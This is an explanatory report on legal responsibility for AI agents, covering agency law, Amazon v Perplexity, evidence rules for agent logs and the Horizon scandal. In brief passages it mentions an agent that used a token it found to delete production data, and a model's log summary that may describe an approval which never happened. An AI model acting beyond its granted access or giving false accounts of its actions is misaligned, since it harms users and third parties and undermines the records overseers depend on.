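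Smaller grants could protect the pump, but they would sometimes prevent companies from drawing fuel safely. A limit of nine units each would keep the total to 90 even if all ten agents drew the maximum. On a day when only six companies needed fuel, however, they could draw just 54 units between them, although 90 would have been safe. In the earlier example, where two sub-agents together exceeded a monthly limit, their permissions came from a single grant that contained the limit, whereas the only common source of the ten companies' grants is the tank's operator.

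Blaming the seventh agent because it was the last to draw fuel would be arbitrary. It took less than any of the six before it, and if it had taken nothing, the eighth would have emptied the tank instead. The tank would still have ended up empty if any single withdrawal were removed, so no agent would be held responsible under a simple counterfactual test.

Audita's formula gives a better account. It excludes the three agents that got nothing, because their requests had no effect on the tank. Saving the pump would have required removing four of the other seven withdrawals, leaving six agents (including the three that originally got nothing) to draw 90 units. The smallest set therefore has four members, and each of the seven agents has a grade of 1/4. But none is culpable, because none breached a duty.

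A shared quota would have prevented the harm. The tank's software would keep one running total and refuse any withdrawal that left fewer than 10 units. Six agents would get their fuel, and the software would refuse the other four and log each refusal. The software must check the balance and deduct the fuel in a single step. Otherwise, with 25 units left, two agents could check at the same moment, each find that drawing 15 would leave 10, and together empty the tank.

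If the quota failed or nobody had set one up, a duty on the operator would change who answers for the harm. If the estate's rules required the operator to keep 10 units for the pump, releasing the last fuel to the seventh agent would be a recorded breach. Refusing that request and the later ones would have saved the pump, so the operator's failure to enforce the reserve would have a grade of 1. The operator is also better placed to prevent the problem, because it sees every withdrawal while each agent may know only its own grant.

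Such a duty is less effective if the resource is spread across several operators and none of them can see the total. The operators may still be able to act on a warning sign that each can observe. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far within a few minutes. They could do this without working out whose orders were responsible.

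## Contract and agency law: when an agent's act binds someone

Courts have long decided when one party is responsible for the acts of another party or of an unattended machine. They rely mostly on outward evidence, so contract and agency law are the closest existing models for judging AI agents by their records.

### Outward conduct and private intent

Under the objective theory of contract, words and conduct bind a person if a reasonable person in the other party's position would take them as agreement. The person's private intent usually doesn't matter. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a landowner wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. He later claimed that he had been drinking and meant it as a joke. The Supreme Court of Virginia enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken the offer seriously.

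The theory protects people who can't read each other's minds, and someone who deals with an AI agent needs the same protection. If an agent working for Northgate Joinery emails Aldous Timber an order for £450 of oak, Aldous Timber can rely only on the email. The supplier doesn't know what Northgate's finance manager wanted, and perhaps no human thought about that particular order.

States of mind still matter in some exceptions, including the rule on mistakes. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com, a website in Singapore listed printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts held the contracts void because the buyers knew or believed that the price was an error, and the evidence for this included their chat messages. Records can sometimes prove what people knew, but only if they wrote it down.

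### How statutes attribute automated acts

Attributing an act to someone means treating it legally as theirs. The main American statute on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In their comments, the drafters treated the software as a tool and made its user responsible for the results. They also anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day let such tools act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

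The federal E-SIGN Act similarly allows electronic agents to form contracts, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, but it contains no test for attribution.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one is more specific than the American statutes. According to the text and guide published by UNCITRAL (2025), a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed the automated steps that formed it. Article 7 then sets out how to attribute those steps:

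1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure decides the matter between them.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome isn't enough on its own to prevent attribution.

Suppose the agent orders £900 of oak although its grant has a limit of £500 per order. With no agreed procedure, the order is attributed to Northgate. If Northgate and Aldous had agreed that an order counts only when it comes with a signed grant that covers it, the order would probably not be attributed to Northgate. An authorisation record could therefore determine attribution, but only because both parties had agreed in advance to use it that way.

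Article 8, which countries can choose to omit, covers automated actions that the party behind them could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. If Northgate's agent orders 40,000 hinges instead of 40, the seller's own records of a dozen earlier orders for 40 would be good evidence that it should have noticed. A first-time seller would have less reason to be suspicious. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8.

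The guide explains that the Model Law avoids the words "decision" and "autonomous" because they might imply that a system has an independent will. The Model Law covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems whose outputs nobody can predict exactly. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft contract terms that build on the Model Law, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

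Some companies already address attribution in their own terms. The retailer Best Buy treats purchases made through digital agents as if the customer had made them personally, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. That puts considerable risk on customers. In a Visa study of 22 AI models described in the same article, agents failed about 43% of shopping tasks, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that didn't meet the user's requirements.

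A company can also be responsible for what its software tells a customer. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled this out. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal in British Columbia called a remarkable submission. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without considering what anyone at Air Canada, or the chatbot, had intended, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The customer had kept a screenshot of the conversation. This was a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts.

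### Quoine v B2C2: what the programmer knew

Attribution does not help when the dispute is about a mistake and the outcome legally depends on what one side knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that set prices from the other orders on the exchange. One of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems stopped them from generating new orders, and orders ran low. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price.

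The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so these customers, who paid 10, paid about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12. No human on either side took part in the trades. Quoine noticed them the next day and reversed them, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The trades were made by programs, which have no knowledge of their own. Four of the five judges held that, for a deterministic program, a court should examine the programmer's state of mind from the time of writing the program until the contract forms. They asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake.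 The evidence didn't show either. The majority also held that the common-law rule covers only mistakes about a contract's terms, and that the customers had instead been mistaken about how the exchange would work.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. He considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. A court could apply much of his test using records of the prices and the fault, but the majority's test required Boonen to explain in court why he had chosen the number 10. A history of the program's settings could confirm when he chose it and the market price at the time, but not his reason. Lord Mance's test could, however, take a profit away from a trader who had done nothing wrong and had relied on a promise that completed trades were final.

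The majority's approach is hard to apply to agents that run on language models, because often nobody chooses the price beforehand. The trial judge had limited his reasoning to deterministic programs. If Northgate's agent negotiated an absurdly good price, a court might examine what the finance manager knew when she gave it instructions, or what she learned while it was negotiating. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's approach because it covers what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. But it doesn't specify when to assess that knowledge, which was a large part of the disagreement in Quoine.

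### Three ways to bind a principal

Agency law decides when one person's act binds another. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes three doctrines that matter here, and English law has close equivalents. Suppose Northgate gives its purchasing agent a grant to buy oak boards from Aldous Timber for up to £500 per order. The agent then places three orders. If the same rules apply to software, the results are:

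| Order | Compared with the grant | Does it bind Northgate? |
|---|---|---|
| £450 of oak from Aldous, plus £20 for delivery | delivery isn't listed | yes, through actual authority |
| £900 of oak from Aldous | over the limit | yes, through apparent authority, if Aldous reasonably believed the agent could place it |
| £600 of hinges from a new seller | wrong goods, wrong seller and over the limit | only if Northgate later ratifies the order |

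**Actual authority** depends on what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants, given what the principal has communicated to it. It includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as Wu (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. A human buyer would reasonably assume that permission to order oak includes paying a normal delivery charge, but a program that compared the order strictly with the grant would report the charge as a violation. The grant can also be broader than the agent's actual authority. If the finance manager tells the agent to order nothing this week but leaves the grant unchanged, an order on Tuesday would match the grant but lack actual authority.

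Apparent authority exists only if the third party's reasonable belief in the agent's authority comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose Northgate had emailed Aldous that the agent "handles all our timber orders", and had paid for several earlier orders of £800 without complaint. Suppose also that Aldous had never seen the £500 limit and had no reason to suspect one. The £900 order would then bind Northgate, even if a perfect log and authorisation record together proved that the agent had exceeded its permission.

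Northgate can reduce this risk by giving Aldous the relevant part of the record. If every order comes with a signed grant stating the limit, Aldous could hardly claim it reasonably believed that the agent could spend £900. The agent's own statements, such as a claim that it has permission to spend £5,000, generally can't create apparent authority because they don't come from Northgate. But if Northgate set up the agent's email account under the title "purchasing manager", a supplier could reasonably rely on that title.

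**Ratification** is approval given after the agent has acted. The hinge seller had never heard of Northgate and relied only on the agent's message, so there was neither actual nor apparent authority. If the finance manager discovers the order, decides the hinges are useful and has them fitted to doors, Northgate has approved the purchase through its conduct. The law then treats the order as if the agent had authority from the beginning. The order would still violate a policy like P-7, the earlier rule that approval must come before an email goes out, because ratification affects Northgate's obligation to the seller, not whether the agent followed Northgate's internal rules.

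Ratification is judged by outward conduct, but it normally also requires the principal to know the important facts. If a carpenter used the hinges without knowing where they came from, the order might still not bind Northgate. To show ratification, the seller would need evidence that somebody with power to approve the purchase knew about it, such as a message from the manager or a log of when she opened the invoice.

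### Where the analogy fails

The law doesn't treat AI agents as legal agents. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe obligations. The definition of actual authority also fits AI agents poorly if applied literally, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

The differences affect who can be sued. If a human buyer exceeded the £500 limit, Northgate could sue the buyer for its loss. If the purchase didn't bind Northgate at all, the seller could usually sue the buyer instead, because people who claim to act for a principal implicitly promise that they have authority. Software owes no such duties and has no money to pay damages. If the seller had cut the hinges to order and Northgate refused them, the seller would need a claim against Northgate on some other ground, or against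 the company that supplied the agent.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems, without assuming that it can solve them. Like human agents, AI agents may know things their principals don't, have discretion over how to carry out a task and fail to serve their principals' interests. Principals address these problems in human agents by offering incentives, monitoring work and enforcing rules. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well for systems whose reasoning is hard to interpret and which operate very quickly and on a large scale. A bonus or the threat of dismissal, for example, has no obvious equivalent for a model. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Action logs and authorisation records would contribute most directly to visibility.

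Desai and Riedl (2025) are less worried in *Responsible AI Agents*. They argue that the ways programs interact already provide means of controlling AI agents, and that these may restrain them better than rules restrain human agents. For instance, a payment service can refuse a request that exceeds a limit. They also oppose legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the agents do. Their optimism is most convincing for limits that a service can check, such as a price, and less so for cases like the trail shoes in the earlier payment example, where every check succeeded but the buyer still got the wrong product.

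*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers design agents to obey those duties. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, but a human or a company would still have to pay.

Wu applies the analogy to the company behind the software rather than to the software itself. On this view, the provider is the party that can hold or exceed delegated authority, and the test is on whose behalf the agent was acting. This gives an injured party someone to sue, but it also requires a court to decide what the provider used its access for.

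### Amazon v. Perplexity: the user agrees and the platform refuses

When an agent works on somebody else's system, the system's owner may have forbidden an act that the user allowed. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the leading case on this conflict.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and start a purchase. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. In October 2025 Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from using the store and to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity had declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November.

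Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Amazon also sued under a similar Californian law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the closest precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Users had given Power, another social network, access to their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California and other western states, held that Facebook could still withdraw Power's permission.

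On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that precedent and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. A central issue was whether the user's consent was enough (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the store and required the company to destroy Amazon data they had collected. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal.

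An authorisation record would not have resolved this disagreement. Even if Perplexity had produced a signed grant from every user, Amazon could have replied that users can't give permission on Amazon's behalf. The dispute was over the first link in the delegation chain, namely whether an account holder's rights include the right to send an agent.

### How network architecture decided the appeal

The Ninth Circuit did not decide which permission mattered more. On 4 August 2026 it threw out the injunction on the ground that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. If Perplexity hadn't accessed them, it didn't need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court broke down the process:

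1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The assistant analyses the page and sends information, including screenshots, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers instruct the assistant what to do on the page.
4. The browser carries this out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing it, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or organisation. The court considered the assistant a tool, however advanced it was. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It warned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

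Chesney had treated Power Ventures as settling the matter. The appeal judges noted that the Power Ventures court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had concentrated on authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray, the judges thought Meta's case against BrandTotal was a closer comparison. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant was more active than that extension, but in both cases the company's own servers didn't contact the platform.

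| Product | What contacts the platform | Who accessed it under the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| Power's social network | Power's service, with users' permission | Power, as the court assumed |
| BrandTotal's extension | the user's browser | not BrandTotal, for data already on the user's computer |
| Perplexity's assistant in Comet | the user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | the user, on the evidence so far |

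The holding concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under two computer-access statutes on the evidence then available. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. National Law Review suggests that the result could change if, for example, the provider contacts the platform from its own servers, controls the login credentials or starts an activity without a specific instruction from the user.

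A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), says this may leave users exposed, since they are the ones who accepted those terms. Amazon could try to enforce them against a customer who used Comet, even if it had no CFAA claim against Perplexity.

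Wu criticises the district court for letting a platform's objection end a permission that the user still gave, and the appeal court for relying on where the software runs, which is a poor guide as more agents move to providers' own servers. If two agents make the same purchase on a shopper's instruction, only the one that runs in the cloud might expose its provider to a CFAA claim. Wu proposes a presumption that a provider inherits the user's permission while its agent carries out the user's task. Amazon could rebut this by showing that Perplexity had used a particular session for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product.

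Amazon's servers would have recorded the requests made during that session, but not the user's instruction or what Perplexity did with the information. Wu expects Amazon to get the rest through discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit must hand over evidence. The presumption would therefore work best if providers kept complete logs that linked each request to an instruction.

### What has happened since August

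Amazon asked for a larger panel of judges to rehear the appeal. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, and no judge requested a vote on whether to rehear it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the refusal left the August ruling in place.

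Ten days later, Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta. Users who sent it to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use. Those terms bind the customers who agreed to them, not Meta, but Amazon's complaints were about Meta. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials, while Meta maintains that the agent cannot see them.

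Muse runs on a virtual computer that Meta provides in the cloud, not on the shopper's own machine, so it could raise the question about control that the Ninth Circuit left open. Meta has also said that Muse's browsing will appear as the user's own activity. Amazon's log of a Muse session might therefore look like a log of ordinary shopping. The same problem arises when an agent logs in with a user's password. Amazon did distinguish Muse from human shoppers, but has not explained how.

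On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that "its own servers contradicted". If the accusation concerns which computers contacted Amazon, server logs could undermine the factual basis of the August decision.

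Part of the amended case has survived. Chesney's court heard Perplexity's request to dismiss it on 20 November, and the judge thought at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. If the assistant works differently on those devices from the one the appeals court examined, a court could reach a different conclusion about who accessed Amazon.

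### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which has a similar aim in contract cases, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

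Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault under AB 316, so the statute doesn't make anybody automatically liable. If the car rental firms affected by the PocketOS deletion sued in California, PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic could not argue in their defence that the agent had acted on its own. Cursor could still produce logs showing that the agent found a powerful token in one of PocketOS's files, and PocketOS could argue that Railway's interface should have delayed the deletion. The statute probably wouldn't restrict Railway's defence, because Railway neither developed the agent nor used it.

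The rental firms would still need a legal basis for their claim. If they sued for negligence, they would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty and failed to take reasonable care, which they couldn't do with the logs alone.

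## Logs as evidence in court, and duties to keep them

A judge would have to admit a log as evidence before the rental firms could use it against anyone. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern admission in US federal courts, and most states have similar rules. The party offering a log must show that it is genuine. If the log contains statements by people, that party must also show that the rule against hearsay does not exclude them.

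### Showing that a log is genuine

Rule 901 requires a party offering an item as evidence to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For computer output, the party can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. This standard is low, and the mere possibility that someone altered an electronic record is not enough to exclude it, according to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016). A court can therefore admit a log that has no hash chain or signatures. Those protections matter more when the opponent has a specific reason to suspect tampering.

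Until 2017, a party often needed a live witness to show that a log was genuine. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, prosecutors wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page. The judge would admit it only if the archive's record-keeper travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Two rules that took effect in December 2017 let a party use a written certificate instead:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
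- Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes.

The opponent receives notice before trial and can challenge the certificate. For the PocketOS deletion, a Railway engineer could certify the server's log of the command, and a technician could certify that the copy in court had the same hash as the original on the server.

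A certificate of matching hashes shows that a copy is exact, but the original may still be false. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't guarantee reliability. The current wording of Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the two, because a system that "produces an accurate result" is by definition reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the possible effects of abolishing that clause and covers an official warning that simple machine records might become harder to authenticate.

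A certificate also doesn't establish who was behind an account. In United States v. Browne (2016), Facebook's records linked incriminating messages to an account called "Billy Button", but prosecutors needed other evidence, including a phone found at the defendant's home, to link the account to him. Agents that share a token raise the same problem. A certificate can't replace a witness's opinion either, so in a criminal trial, an engineer who wanted to explain why an agent deleted a volume would have to testify in person.

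### Hearsay and machine records

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the opponent can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so courts usually don't treat purely machine-generated records as hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), as summarised by Justia, the Ninth Circuit held that a marker on a Google Earth image was not hearsay, because the program had placed and labelled it without human intervention. Prosecutors had offered the image with the marker at the coordinates of an arrest, which a Border Patrol agent had recorded on a handheld GPS device. A marker placed and labelled by hand would have been "classic hearsay". The court considered malfunction and tampering to be matters of authentication, which the defendant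 had not raised at trial.

Notes that people type into a log need an exception to the hearsay rule, usually the one for business records. According to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the organisation must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. A court can still exclude a record if its source or method of preparation suggests that it is untrustworthy. A note that Northgate's finance manager types whenever she approves a payment could qualify. A report that Northgate commissioned after a dispute arose would be harder to admit. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as a business record, because the railway collected such statements mainly for use in litigation.

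Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of a record to prove that something didn't happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such events. In the earlier email case, the firm's opponent could offer the server's log to prove that nobody had granted permission for tx-23. The firm could respond by showing that the log was unreliable. If a harness omits some tool calls from its log, as SWE-agent did in the Hearsay study, the log would be poor evidence that an agent never attempted something.

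### A model's summary in a log entry

Suppose again that Northgate is an American company and that its agent has paid Aldous Timber $900 under a $500 grant. Northgate sues the vendor that supplied the agent. In its defence, the vendor offers one of its own log entries, which combines machine data, a note by Northgate's finance manager and the model's summary.

| Part of the entry | Source | Hearsay? | What a certificate can show |
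|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07, bank transfer, $900, Aldous Timber | harness | no | the harness recorded this call at this time |
| accepted, reference 88213 | bank's server | no | the harness received this reply |
| "Rush order, so the price went up" | finance manager | normally, but not when the vendor uses it against her employer | somebody using her account typed this |
| "Manager approved the higher amount by phone" | model | probably not, under the present wording | the model generated this text |

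The last row matters most to the vendor because it is the only evidence that anyone approved the extra $400. No person asserted it, so under the reasoning in the Google Earth case, the hearsay rule would not exclude it. But the row is very different from a Google Earth marker, which anyone can check by entering the same coordinates again, because a language model may describe a phone call that never took place.

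The business-records exception wouldn't make the summary more trustworthy, because it depends on a person who knew the facts. Certification under Rule 902(13) doesn't solve the problem either. The vendor's engineer could honestly certify that the harness saves whatever the model generates, but certifying that the model's summaries are accurate would require evidence of how often they are wrong. In Browne, the court made a similar distinction within a single record. Facebook's business records could confirm the accounts, dates and times of the messages, but not their content, which Facebook had never checked or relied on.

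A summary may also repeat what a person said. If the model had written "Aldous told me the price had gone up", the supplier's statement would need its own hearsay exception, whether or not the words around it were hearsay. The vendor would do better to certify the time, the tool call and the bank's reply, and to prove the phone call with the manager's testimony or the phone company's records.

Some uses of a summary don't depend on its truth. If the agent showed the manager a message that the payment was within her limit, Northgate could offer the message as evidence of why she didn't stop the payment, even though the message was wrong.

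Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents such testimony. Under Bellin's proposal, courts would exclude the AI's statement unless an exception applied.

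For the Northgate entry, this would probably mean the vendor couldn't use its own model's summary to prove that the manager approved. The "confession" in the PocketOS case is harder to classify. The rules let a party use an opponent's statements against it, so Crane might argue that the text counted as a statement by Cursor or Anthropic. A court would then have to decide whose statement it was.

### Proposed Rule 707

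The Advisory Committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would instead treat some AI output like expert testimony. The party offering the output would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, even if no expert testified.

The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the text but decided not to advance it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It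 ordinarily requires an expert, and a party must give notice before using such evidence.

Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. An agent's log would raise the same difficulty, since ordinary code writes it but much of its content comes from a model. Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

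Even if adopted, Rule 707 wouldn't cover most action logs, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The entry "Manager approved the higher amount by phone" is an ordinary claim of fact, so Bellin's proposal would cover it but Rule 707 wouldn't. Rule 707 could apply if a model read thousands of entries and concluded that a particular agent caused a loss. Under the committee's draft note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The failure-tracing methods described earlier would be hard to defend under this test, because they often missed the exact step in natural failures.

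The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party that claimed generative AI had fabricated a log would first need evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the log was more likely authentic than not, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally requires. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with a deepfake challenge.

### The Post Office Horizon case

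The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran many of these branches entered their transactions in it. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. It also prosecuted many of them.

Software faults caused some of the shortfalls. In 2015, a worker at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen didn't clear, and each time the worker pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another £8,000. After four entries, the accounts showed £24,000 that the branch had never received. The entries were complete and nobody had tampered with them, so a hash chain would have preserved the error. Checking the entries would have required a separate record of the cash delivered.

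Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a court jailed her in 2010 for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers had asked for fuller disclosure about problems with Horizon, but judges refused.

The Post Office was the supposed victim, the keeper of the accounts and, in most cases, the prosecutor. Fujitsu had more detailed transaction records and a list of known errors, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the records and later resisted handing over the list. Sub-postmasters could see that a total was wrong but usually could not find out why.

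A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, eventually obtained the evidence by suing the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because of failures in investigation and disclosure. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

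### The presumption that computers work properly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. Courts have since presumed that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

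The barrister Paul Marshall calls the Law Commission's reasoning a "colossal" error. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* summarises his argument that the Commission falsely believed that operators can see most computer errors and that operators' input causes most of them. The Dalmellington fault undermines both beliefs. Pressing a key more than once may have triggered the extra entries, but a sound system would have recorded the delivery only once.

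The Ministry of Justice, quoted by the professional body BCS, blames the miscarriages on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which it says a change to the presumption would not have prevented. This is partly convincing, because under the old rule the Post Office could probably have found an employee or a Fujitsu engineer to declare that Horizon was working. But the presumption made concealment more effective, because defendants needed evidence of a fault to overcome it and their accuser controlled that evidence.

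Reform has been slow. Lawyers and computer specialists proposed detailed changes in 2020, but the ministry said in 2022 that it had no plans to review the law on computer evidence, according to GRIP's *Law on computer evidence must change*. In January 2025 it opened a 12-week call for evidence (New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) describes its terms). Members of the House of Lords have since debated a formal amendment. During that process a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports.

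The ministry has suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. An agent's log would be hard to classify under such a rule, because one entry can contain a user's message, a model's text and a server's reply.

A company that relies on its own agents' logs is in much the same position as the Post Office. American courts don't apply the English presumption, but an opponent who can't inspect a system will struggle to find grounds for challenging its certificate. A court could reduce the company's advantage by requiring it to disclose the harness's known faults and recent changes, and to list everyone who can edit the log. An independent record, such as a bank's list of transfers, would help more.

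### When a log is missing

In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the sanctions for lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace what it lost. The consequences then depend on what the court finds:

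- If the loss harms the other party's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting that party present evidence about the loss.
- If the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it, the court may presume that it was unfavourable, instruct the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

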